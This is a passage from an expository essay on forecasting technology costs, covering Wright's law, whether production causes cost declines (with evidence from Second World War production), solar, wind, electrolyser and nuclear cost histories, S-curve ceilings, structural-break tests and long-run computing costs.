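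Counting how many outcomes fall inside a range is not enough, because a forecaster can always succeed by making the range enormous. One solution is to score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. For a forecast of log cost that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the score is, apart from a constant,

score = −log *s* − (*error*)² / (2*s*²)

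The first term penalizes wide ranges and the second penalizes overconfidence. With *s* at 0.7, an error of 0.26, about the size of the miss for solar modules in 2023, scores 0.29. With *s* at 0.3, the same error scores 0.83, so a more confident forecaster would have done better. If the error had been 1.0, the score would have been −0.66 with *s* at 0.7 and −4.35 with *s* at 0.3.

The test would also need many technologies from different industries. With 50 independent outcomes, the share that falls inside an accurate 90% range would typically differ from 90% by about four percentage points, so the test could detect ranges that contain only 70% of outcomes. Fifty energy technologies would provide much less information because they share materials, interest rates and government policies.

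Researchers could partly test the method now instead of waiting another decade. Farmer and Lafond settled on it in 2015, using data that ended no later than 2013. Anyone who can find comparable later prices for the same technologies can apply the method unchanged and score its forecasts against more than ten years of new data.

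## Whether production causes costs to fall

A learning curve can forecast costs well even if production has no effect on them, but a government that buys solar modules to make them cheaper is relying on production to lower their cost. At a learning rate of 20%, buying enough extra modules to double cumulative production should make them 20% cheaper than they would otherwise have been, but only if production causes the whole decline in cost. If production causes none of the decline, the purchases will not reduce the cost.

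### Rival explanations

Wright explained falling costs mainly by learning by doing, in which workers and managers improve by making the product. Psychologists see the same pattern when people practise tasks such as reading inverted text. Because they control the amount of practice, they know that it causes the improvement. Nobody controls an industry's production in this way, and *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reviews several other explanations.

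Costs can fall as production grows for reasons other than practice. One is economies of scale, the basis of Goddard's formula. Another is research spending. In the specialty chemicals that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied, costs tracked production most closely where the company had run research projects on the manufacturing process. A cheaper process is worth more to a company that makes a lot of the product, so production may encourage the research that then lowers the cost. In that case extra orders would still reduce costs, but through research rather than practice.

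Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to how much of the product anyone makes, such as discoveries in other industries. Researchers call this exogenous progress and usually represent it by a time trend. Lower costs can also raise production, because lower prices attract more buyers. Thompson simulated an industry in which cost depended only on time and lasting random shocks, and buyers responded to price. Learning-curve regressions on the simulated data still showed an effect of experience, although there was none.

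### Nordhaus's critique

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined exogenous progress and reverse causality in a model with two equations. It assumes that price equals cost and that production grows exponentially, so annual and cumulative production grow at the same rate:

*m* = *a* + *bg*

*g* = *d* + *εm*

Here *m* is the yearly fall in log cost and *g* is the yearly growth in log production. In the first equation, *a* is the progress that comes with time and *b* is the true effect of experience. In the second, *d* is the growth in demand that would occur at a constant price, and *ε* is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Solving the two equations gives

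*m* = (*a* + *bd*) / (1 − *bε*) and *g* = (*d* + *aε*) / (1 − *bε*)

A researcher who fits Wright's law attributes the whole decline to experience and estimates the exponent as *m*/*g*, which is

(*a* + *bd*) / (*d* + *aε*) = *b* + *a*(1 − *bε*) / (*d* + *aε*)

The last term is the bias. When there is some exogenous progress and *bε* is less than one, the bias is positive, so the researcher overestimates learning. The bias disappears if *a* is zero, even when buyers respond strongly to price.

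If *a* is 0.03, *b* is 0.2, *d* is 0.07 and *ε* is 1, log cost falls by 0.055 a year and log production grows by 0.125. The ratio of these trends, 0.44, corresponds to a learning rate of 26%, but the true rate is 13%. The same trends would appear if there were no learning and *a* were 0.055, or if there were no exogenous progress and *b* were 0.44. A subsidy that doubled cumulative production would cut the cost by 13% in the original example, by 26% if learning were the only cause, and not at all if there were no learning.

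Adding a time trend to the regression should in principle separate the effect of experience from that of time, but it rarely does when production has grown steadily. The formula with both terms failed in the 2013 comparison for the same reason. When Nordhaus added a time trend to regressions for individual products, the estimated effect of experience often changed by more than a factor of ten.

The bias does little harm to a forecast that assumes demand will keep growing as before, since all three versions of the example predict the same cost. It matters much more in energy-system models used to choose which technologies to build. These models count later savings as a benefit of each unit bought today, so their results include too much of the technology whose learning rate is most overestimated.

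### Progress without production

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly without commercial production. Wright's law can't describe these cases if *x* counts only commercial units, because *x* would be zero and its logarithm undefined. Funk and Magee attribute the improvements to deliberate research and development that created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller.

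These cases prove that technologies can progress without commercial production. They don't show how common such progress is, because Funk and Magee looked for technologies that had improved. Production may still have an effect once a product is on sale. Funk and Magee say that the same three mechanisms can continue after that point, and that researchers still need to measure how much these mechanisms contribute compared with production. Policymakers can conclude that funding research is a reasonable way to improve a technology that is not yet ready to sell, and forecasters can conclude that a product's progress begins before its first commercial unit.

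Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, compared how well time and effort explain improvement in 28 areas of technology. They measured technical performance instead of cost, and their measure of effort was mostly the number of patents instead of units produced. They had production data only for integrated circuits. An exponential trend over time explained more than 70% of the variation in log performance in all 28 areas, while a power law in the number of patents explained less than half of it in nine areas. According to the 2014 working-paper version, performance kept improving exponentially even in areas where the number of patents did not grow exponentially.

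Magee and colleagues conclude that when designs change, Wright's law appears to be a "shadow" of Moore's law, and that experience curves may be more relevant to a single design made in one factory. Their data don't justify that conclusion, because they use patent counts as a substitute for production, and a poor one. A noisy measure of effort will fit badly even if effort drives progress, whereas time is measured perfectly and almost any steadily improving series fits it well. The result gives forecasters a reason to prefer a time trend to one based on patents, but it doesn't show whether a government could make a product cheaper by buying more of it.

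### The Second World War as a natural experiment

To separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time, researchers need cases where production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues found one in American military production during the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the country made about two-thirds of all the equipment the two sides produced.

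Battlefield needs determined most of this demand. In 1940, officials had 12 criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they had three: fast delivery, keeping the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Cost still had some influence, because an efficient supplier could expect more orders and the military could choose the cheaper of two similar planes.

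Demand later fell again, which broke the usual link between time and cumulative production. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling, as Wright's law predicts. Pure economies of scale would have raised it. But Mishina found that productivity at the B-17 plant in Seattle stopped growing when Boeing scaled down production, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of the savings there. Lafond and colleagues found that this conclusion did not hold across their larger sample.

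They assembled three datasets:

- monthly labour hours per unit in 152 series, of which 124 cover aircraft, five cover ships and 23 cover Ford products, mostly vehicles
- an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, taken from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives
- ten monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches.

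Many of these products had been made before the war, so Lafond and colleagues added an estimate of earlier production for the cost and price data. American factories, for example, had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so the researchers set initial experience for each aircraft model at 20% of its wartime output.

Their main regression used changes from one observation to the next:

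change in log cost = *α* + *β* × (change in log cumulative production) + *γ* × (change in log output) + noise

The constant *α* is the decline that comes with time, *β* is the effect of experience and *γ* is the effect of scale. The scale effect was close to zero in all three datasets, so the table compares regressions without it. The learning rates follow from the estimates of *β*.

| Data | Learning rate if experience is the only explanation | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of decline due to time |
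|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In the labour data, log hours per unit fell by 0.066 a month, and time accounted for 0.022 of this. The three shares average about half, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the contributions of experience and time as roughly similar. Leaving out time raised the estimated learning rate in every dataset, as Nordhaus had predicted, but the error was far smaller than in ordinary peacetime data.

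The three results differ in reliability. The labour estimates hardly changed under different statistical methods. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when each branch could have its own time trend, although the margin of error was large. The estimates also depend on how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Lafond and colleagues calculate that, under plausible assumptions, the share due to time could be as high as 70%.

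The cause of the time trend is also unclear. In the labour data, the trend is a fall of about 23% a year, much faster than normal peacetime progress. New machinery probably explains part of it, since machines can reduce labour hours by more than they reduce total cost. When Thompson collected better data on capital for the wartime Liberty ships, most of the apparent learning turned out to come from investment in equipment and shipyards. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending for individual products, so some of what they attribute to experience or time may be due to research.

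Despite these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that large orders can lower costs, though weaker evidence of how much they would lower the cost of a modern product. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, whereas solar modules and batteries have improved through successive new designs. The effect also varied widely between products, so Lafond and colleagues recommend subsidising production only where a product's own history suggests that experience lowers its cost.

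### Aircraft plants with no room to spare

Even a military that cares little about price will send orders to factories that can deliver. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) studied monthly records from 61 American aircraft plants that made 83 models during the war. Plants with more cumulative production had already been more productive over the previous 12 months, which suggests that orders followed productivity. This is another form of reverse causality, and it could also affect Lafond and colleagues' labour data, which come mostly from aircraft plants. Analysing changes, as they did, removes permanent differences between plants, but it wouldn't remove the effect of officials favouring plants they expected to improve quickly.

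Ilzetzki needed variation in orders that did not depend on how good a particular plant was. For each production line, he predicted monthly output from how many similar aircraft all the other lines in the country produced. He divided aircraft into six broad types, including bombers, fighters and transports, and military strategy largely determined the balance between them. In August 1943, for example, the air force lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent to attack Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of its fighters. The losses strengthened the case for fighter escorts, regardless of how efficient any one fighter plant was.

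A 1% increase in demand raised aircraft output per hour of labour by about a third of a percent within a year. Output relative to labour and factory space combined rose by a similar amount, so the gain did not come simply from larger factories.

The gains were largest in plants that were already short of capacity. Ilzetzki measured capacity use by how fully each plant used its shifts early in the war, and compared plants above and below the median. After the same increase in demand, the busier plants gained 60% more in labour productivity and twice as much in output relative to labour and space. A factory with idle equipment can add a shift, but one that already runs day and night has to find a better method. The busier plants appear to have been more likely to replace custom building with assembly lines. They also sent more work to outside suppliers and did better at limiting absences. Ilzetzki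 calls this "learning by necessity" because the improvement came from deliberate changes that managers had to make, not just from repeating the work.

Plants did not become busy at random, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result. The busier plants were older on average, but adjusting for age made the gap slightly larger. Ilzetzki's estimates also leave out anything that all the plants learned from one another, so the total effect of demand on the industry may have been greater.

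The two wartime studies disagree about whether current or cumulative production matters. Lafond and colleagues found almost no effect of current output after allowing for experience, while Ilzetzki found that the effect of experience faded quickly after allowing for current output. Ilzetzki warns that the two effects are hard to separate and that his method predicts current demand better than cumulative demand. If savings depend on current output, they could disappear when a government ends a subsidy and the orders stop. Both studies support the narrower conclusion that higher demand made production more efficient. Ilzetzki's results also suggest that new orders may do less for productivity in an industry with many idle factories.

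### How much a subsidy could achieve

If experience causes only half of a product's cost decline, a subsidy has to pay for far more production to reach a given cost. At an apparent learning rate of 20%, the cost halves when cumulative production reaches about nine times its current level. Halving the exponent in Wright's law squares that multiple, so halving the cost through experience alone would require cumulative production of about 74 times the current level.

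The half of the decline that comes with time makes waiting more attractive. If log cost has been falling by 0.10 a year and half of that comes with time, the cost will halve in about 14 years even if cumulative production stops growing. A government therefore has to weigh the price of early purchases against the value of having a cheap technology sooner, which may be large if the technology replaces coal. Lafond and colleagues also recommend supporting innovation more broadly, because so much progress does not depend on making the product.

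The share of a particular product's cost decline that production caused could be very different from half, and a history of steady growth is not enough to determine it. A product whose output has fluctuated, like Danish wind turbines, offers better evidence, but only if something other than its own price caused the fluctuations. A sudden change in subsidies could be such a cause, as long as the government did not make it because costs were already falling.

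## Why technologies improve at different rates and why trends bend

In Farmer and Lafond's records, transistors became nearly 40% cheaper each year, while carbon black became about 1% cheaper and US nuclear power became more expensive. Forecasters can estimate these rates from past data and use them in formulas without knowing what causes them. Knowing the causes would help a forecaster who has no long record to work from, or who needs to know when a steady trend is likely to slow.

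### Linked components

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation based on how the parts of a design depend on one another. Their model treats a technology as a set of components, which can be physical parts or steps in a manufacturing process. The component costs add up to the total cost. Changing one component also changes the cost of those linked to it, as when a heavier engine needs a stronger frame. The model then repeats four steps:

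1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components whose costs depend on it, including itself. Call their number *d*.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of these *d* components.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise, keep the old ones.

The first case is a single component, where each attempt at improvement draws a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, the chance that a new draw is lower is *c*, and a lower draw cuts the cost by half on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore *c*²/2, so progress slows as the cost declines. The average cost after *t* attempts is exactly 1/(1 + *t*), or 0.1 after nine attempts and 0.01 after 99.

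Attempts to lower costs succeed less often when components are linked. When a single component costs 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds. When three linked components cost 0.1 each, an attempt succeeds only if their new costs total less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts. If all the costs then halve, the success rate falls to half its previous level for the single component and to an eighth for the linked three.

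For long runs, McNerney and colleagues derive a power law:

cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*))

The constant *γ* measures how hard it is to improve an individual component, and equals 1 in these examples. The relationship between cost and attempts has the same form as Wright's law, with attempts in place of cumulative production. If *γd* is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. If *γd* is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, a common learning rate in real data. The total number of components affects how long the power law takes to appear, but not its slope.

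In real designs, some components have more links than others. A component can become cheaper through any redesign that includes it, so the smallest such redesign determines how fast its cost falls in the long run. The slowest-improving component eventually accounts for most of the cost and limits the whole technology. In simulations with seven components, costs fell smoothly when four of them were equally slow, but stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply when one was much slower than the rest. This could be one reason some technologies have more erratic costs than others.

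The model is hard to test. Engineers record which parts of a design affect one another, but the number of links they find depends on how finely they divide the design. Nobody can measure *γ* separately or count attempts directly, so a test needs a substitute for the number of attempts, such as cumulative production. The model also assumes that inventors search at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and that the links never change. It is best read as a plausible reason to expect simpler, more modular designs to improve faster.

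### What made solar modules cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, used engineering data instead of a general model. They wrote an equation for the cost of a solar module per watt:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield)

Plant costs, which include labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, fall per module as factories grow. Yield is the share of production that is not faulty. Kavlak and colleagues put values into the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012, when modules cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

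The savings are hard to divide between causes because the causes' effects multiply. Module efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. At 1980 costs, this gain alone would have saved about $11 a watt. After all the other improvements, it would have saved only about $2.50. Kavlak and colleagues solve this by representing the cost of each of the three parts with a logarithmic average of its starting and final values. These averages add up to about $12.30. Multiplying that sum by the logarithm of 13/8, which is 0.49, gives the saving due to efficiency, $6 of the $25 fall, or 24%.

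| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

No single cause dominated the whole period, which Kavlak and colleagues suggest may explain why costs fell so steadily. Typical factories grew from 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980 to 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012, so scale became the largest source of savings just as efficiency gains were slowing.

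Kavlak and colleagues then grouped these changes by the activity behind them. They attributed 59% of the decline to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing, which they defined narrowly as small improvements from routine production. By this definition, the practice that Wright emphasised did little to make solar modules cheaper. But growing sales paid for private research and larger factories. Assuming that half of the research was private, they estimated that policies to expand the market contributed about 60% of the decline. The estimate attributes all the private research and factory growth to those policies, though some of it might have happened without them.

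The percentages also depend on the cost equation. In an earlier decomposition, Nemet attributed 46% of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8% here. The estimates differ mainly because Nemet assumed that all costs depended on factory size. The finding that many causes mattered is more reliable than any one percentage.

A breakdown like this can show which sources of progress are running out. Yield had reached 95% by 2012, so perfect yield could cut costs by only another 5%. The breakdown is less useful for estimating how far costs can fall. In one illustrative scenario, Kavlak and colleagues improved most variables by 25%, raised yield to 100% and made factories ten times larger. The cost fell to 44% of its 2012 level, or about $0.48 a watt. By 2023 modules cost about $0.26 a watt in 2020 dollars, already well below the scenario's figure.

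### Estimating rates from patents

Few technologies have such detailed cost data, but many have patents. Patents cite earlier patents, and these citations form a network. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) tested which features of this network best predicted the measured yearly improvement rates of 30 technologies. The most reliable was centrality, which is roughly how many chains of citations pass through a patent. Technologies whose patents were more central tended to improve faster. They checked this by repeatedly fitting the relationship to some of the technologies and predicting the rates of the others.

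Centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in improvement rates, a correlation of 0.8. The typical error is therefore about 60% as large as it would be if a forecaster guessed the average rate for every technology. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that an earlier method, in which Benson and Magee used citations and publication dates, explained 76% of the variation across 28 technologies. With so few technologies, part of that fit could be overfitting, so accuracy on technologies left out of the fit matters more.

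The link may exist because a central technology can draw on progress in many other fields. *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) uses US patents to model how innovation in one field depends on innovation in the fields it relies on.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) extends the centrality method to 1,757 technologies, which cover almost the whole US patent system. The estimated rates range from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. Most of these technologies have no performance record, so nobody can check their estimates directly. The method is useful for judging whether a new technology is likely to improve quickly or slowly, but it estimates improvement in technical performance, not cost. It also gives each technology a single rate and doesn't predict when that rate will change.

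### How a sum of components bends a curve

The decline in a technology's total cost can slow even when every component follows its old trend. Suppose two parts cost $50 each. The log cost of one falls by 0.10 a year, and the other stays at $50. The log of the total cost initially falls by 0.05 a year, because the improving part makes up half of the total. As that part becomes cheaper, its share of the total shrinks, and the total falls at a slower rate.

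| Years from start | Actual total | Forecast from the initial 5% rate | Current yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 5.0% |
| 10 | $68 | $61 | 2.7% |
| 20 | $57 | $37 | 1.2% |
| 30 | $52 | $22 | 0.5% |

The total cannot fall below the $50 fixed part. Even without a fixed part, the total's rate of decline slows towards that of its slowest part, so curves for products made of several parts should usually flatten unless the slower parts speed up.

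The bend is hard to see in the total alone. A forecaster with the first ten years of data would measure an average decline of 3.8% a year and predict $47 for year 20, about 18% too low. If the yearly volatility were 0.05, the random-walk formula would give this forecast a standard deviation of 0.22 in log terms. The error is 0.19, so it would look like chance. With separate records for the two parts, the forecaster could have seen the problem from the start.

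### A floor for wind power

Onshore wind is a real example of this. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. The other costs of building a wind farm, such as foundations, grid connections, installation and permits, have shown no downward trend in almost three decades of data. If both trends continue, wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually approach a floor of about $35. At 4% a year, the remaining $8 gap would take about 17 years to halve.

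For solar power, the module and the rest of the plant have each become about 12% cheaper a year, so total cost has followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that solar differs from wind for a physical reason. Wind turbines became cheaper per watt largely by growing, which made them harder to install, while solar panels stayed about the same size.

The floor depends on financing and non-turbine costs, so it is not a physical limit. In 2022, the average wind farm had to earn about 12% of its construction cost each year for investors and maintenance, and each kilowatt of capacity generated about 2,100 kilowatt-hours. At those rates, a floor of $35 implies non-turbine costs of about $610 per kilowatt. But these costs ranged from $200 to $1,500 across countries in 2023, which corresponds to floors of about $11 to $86. Cheaper finance would also lower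 the $35 floor, to about $26 if investors recovered 6% a year instead of 9%.

This floor still has better support than the ones energy modellers imposed on solar power, because it is based on a measured component that has not improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer also repeated their wind forecast without the most recent data, and the result did not differ significantly from what actually happened. The main risk is that builders learn to standardise installation, which is possible even though nothing in the past record suggests it will happen.

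### Water electrolysers

For a newer technology, the forecaster may have to guess each component's learning rate. *The structure of technological learning* divides the cost of an electrolyser project into the stack that splits the water, the supporting equipment, and engineering and construction. The last two account for most of the cost. The study assumes a learning rate of 20% for stacks, which factories can mass-produce, and 10% for everything else.

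Suppose the stack is 30% of a project's cost. After five doublings of cumulative production, the whole project costs 51% of what it did originally. Applying the stack's learning rate to the whole project would give a prediction of 33%.

The result also depends on whether learning is local or global. If American builders learn only from projects in the United States, the country needs about 54 gigawatts of electrolysers to bring non-stack costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If builders everywhere learn from one another, reaching that cost takes about 189 gigawatts, but installations in every country count towards the total. Under a forecast in which the United States builds 10 of the world's 98 new gigawatts by 2030, the estimated American cost differs by about $215 per kilowatt between the two assumptions. Global learning is more plausible for supporting equipment, which can be standardised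 and exported, than for construction, which depends on local workers and permits.

### Nuclear power and costs that rise

US nuclear plants are an exception to the assumption that costs fall as builders gain experience. According to the Institute for Progress, commercial plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. In *Nuclear Power*, a review of research on construction costs, Van Doren reports that the cost of a plant more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative US capacity, which under Wright's law is a learning rate below −100%.

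Changing designs cannot fully explain rising nuclear construction costs, because later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, according to MIT News's report on *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). The paper identifies falling productivity in installing materials such as concrete and steel as one problem. It also finds that construction coped badly with conditions that varied between sites and over time. A factory can control such conditions much better, which may partly explain why solar modules improved and nuclear plants did not.

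The component model cannot produce a history like this, because it rejects every change that raises the cost. Regulators and builders sometimes have to accept such changes, for example to make a plant safer.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear costs tend to rise everywhere. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries, because earlier work had concentrated on the United States and France. It measures overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest to pay. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that this leaves out a large expense, and they accuse Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of cherry-picking data. Leaving out interest matters when construction is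 slow. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows that US reactors under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident took up to 13–17 years to build. Their overnight costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while French costs rose more modestly. The national differences suggest that rising costs are not inevitable, but they don't show that a country with rising costs can easily reverse the trend.

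Extrapolation can still work when costs rise, as long as the forecaster doesn't assume the slope is negative. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the log cost of US nuclear power rose by 0.13 a year, which extrapolates to a 3.7-fold increase in cost over ten years. A forecaster who instead applied a typical learning rate of 20% would have predicted that costs would fall.

### S-curves and their ceilings

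Performance can also slow because a technology approaches a limit. Forecasters often describe this with a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest halfway up and then levels off:

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as *y* = *L* e^(−*kt*₀) e^(*kt*). Data from this period can determine the growth rate and the starting level, but a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits about as well as a low ceiling with an early one.

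For example, a technology with a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 0.3 and a midpoint in year 20 has a performance of 4.7 in year 10. A curve with the same growth rate, a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint near year 28 reaches 5.0 in the same year. By year 30, the first curve has reached 95 and the second 668.

Small measurement errors can change the estimated ceiling greatly. A logistic curve fitted to the exact values for years 0, 5 and 10 gives the true ceiling of 100. If the last value is 5% too low, the estimated ceiling drops to 35. If it is 5% too high, no logistic curve with a finite ceiling fits the three points. With values from years 10, 20 and 30, the same errors in the last value give ceilings of 94 and 106. A logistic fit is most reliable after growth has clearly begun to slow, when the forecaster needs it less. An independent estimate of the ceiling, for example from physics, helps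 much more than a few extra years of early data.

A limit on one technology need not stop progress in the function it performs, because a successor with a higher ceiling may replace it. Suppose a new generation arrives every ten years with ten times the ceiling of the one before, and *k* is 0.5 for all of them. Each generation follows an S-curve, but their total grows tenfold over any ten years. On a logarithmic scale, the total stays within about 8% of a straight line that rises by 26% a year.

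Extending the overall curve assumes that people will keep inventing successor technologies on schedule. The curve doesn't show whether the next generation is nearly ready or has yet to be found.

### Testing for a structural break

Statistical tests can help a forecaster decide whether a trend has changed. If there is a suspected date, the simplest test compares the average yearly change in log cost before and after it:

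*t* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*K* √(1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂))

The averages *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ come from *m*₁ and *m*₂ yearly changes, and *K* is the volatility. A value above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if the trend had stayed the same. The Chow test applies the same idea to regression lines by checking whether two separate lines fit much better than one. It can mislead when costs follow a random walk, because they wander away from any line and can appear to show a break when the drift has not changed. Testing the yearly changes avoids this problem.

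A forecaster who tests for a break in a trend at a particular date needs a reason for choosing that date that does not come from the cost data. For example, the Three Mile Island accident is a reason to test for a break in nuclear costs in 1979. Picking the year in which the chart seems to bend makes a false alarm much more likely. If no date is known in advance, the forecaster can test every feasible date and keep the largest t-statistic, but it must reach about 3 instead of 2 to count as significant. The Bai–Perron method extends the search to several breaks, but it needs enough data between breaks to estimate a separate trend for each period.

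Most technology records are so short that these tests can detect only large changes in trend. The average series in Farmer and Lafond's data has 19 yearly values, which give 18 year-to-year changes. Even if the break is known to fall in the middle of the series, the yearly drift has to shift by about as much as the volatility to be statistically significant. Solar modules have a volatility of 0.15 and a drift of −0.10, so their decline could stop without producing a statistically significant result.

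The test becomes more powerful only slowly as data accumulate. Suppose solar prices had fallen as before for 33 years and then stopped falling. If yearly shocks were independent, the test would need about 13 more years of data to have an even chance of detecting the change. With the correlation between shocks that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, it would need about 35 years. For a technology with the same drift and a volatility of 0.05, detection would take about two years if shocks were independent.

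Finding no break in a trend is therefore weak evidence that the trend continues, especially for a volatile technology. Separate records of the components, like those for wind power, can give an earlier warning of a break.

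## The record of computer hardware

Computing has improved faster than any other technology, and its record is one of the longest. The rate of improvement changed twice, in the 1940s and the mid-2000s, for reasons engineers understand. Forecasters can therefore use the record to see how badly a constant-rate forecast fails when the rate changes.

### From clerks to microprocessors

To put a clerk, an adding machine and a laptop on one chart, a researcher needs a common unit. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, used the speed of calculation by hand. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 has one unit of computer power. One of his formulas for rating machines came from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

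power = (6 + log₂ *memory* + *word length*/2) / ((7 × *addition time* + *multiplication time*)/8)

The numerator measures the information in each operation. The denominator is the average time per operation in seconds, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For a clerk who holds one digit in memory (3.3 bits) and works with five-digit numbers (about 17 bits), both come to about 16, so the clerk's power is 1.

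Nordhaus compared machines built before about 1944 by addition time, because most could do little else. For recent computers he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs for tasks such as playing chess and recognising faces. He then linked all the measures into one index. As a check, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as fast by the linked index. Linking the measures had therefore caused little drift, at least for simple arithmetic.

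Between 1850 and 2006, computers became about two trillion times as fast as hand calculation. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of seven trillion after inflation, and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages, which rose faster than prices. Nearly all of this happened after 1945. The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into yearly percentages.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computation |
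|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–55 | 36% |
| 1955–65 | 35% |
| 1965–75 | 30% |
| 1975–85 | 19% |
| 1985–95 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

A forecaster who extended the old rate from 1945 would have predicted a 6% fall in cost over the next decade, but the cost fell by about 99%. Electronic machines had replaced mechanical ones, and no one could have predicted that from the cost record of adding machines.

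Nordhaus used a Chow test to date the break and found that 1944 fitted best, though neighbouring years fitted almost as well. The change is too large to be one of that test's false positives. Even with a yearly volatility of 0.4, a shift of 0.45 in the yearly change in log cost gives a *t*-statistic of nearly 7. The early data are poor. Only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 had reasonably reliable figures for both price and performance. Estimates of the same machine's performance differed by up to a factor of three, but errors of that size are small compared with a trillionfold improvement.

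The choice of measure matters more. From 1990 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers and related equipment fell by about 16% a year after inflation, while Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computation fell by about 44% a year between 1990 and 2002. The government priced features such as memory and disk size instead of testing how fast a computer worked. Computers also did much more than compute. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, but the Dell computer that contained it cost $809, and the disk drives, ports and case were not improving as quickly as the processor.

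### Faster than exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether such data fit a constant rate. They used Koh and Magee's six series on information technology, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only the values that set a new record and fitted a curve whose doubling time could stay constant or steadily lengthen or shrink. In all six series, the doubling time had shrunk and a statistical test rejected a constant rate.

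A straight line fitted to a long record underestimates recent growth if growth has sped up. Suppose the natural log of performance rises by 0.10 a year for 50 years and by 0.40 a year for the next 50. A regression over the whole century has a slope of 0.25, which implies a 12-fold improvement over the following decade, while the recent rate implies a 55-fold improvement. Using only recent data avoids this error, but leaves fewer observations and so widens the error bars.

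Extrapolating the acceleration is riskier still. If performance doubles every two years and the doubling time shrinks by 0.05 years annually, performance after a decade is only 1.7 times what a constant doubling time would give. After 30 years the ratio is about 6,800. After 40 years the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the trend has to end before then. Two other kinds of curve, one with a single abrupt change of rate and one with a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, fitted the data about as well. Nagy and colleagues could not choose between them, and warned that a good fit to past data does not reliably predict the future. By 2011, several of the trends that people call "Moore's law" had already slowed.

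### Several curves under one name

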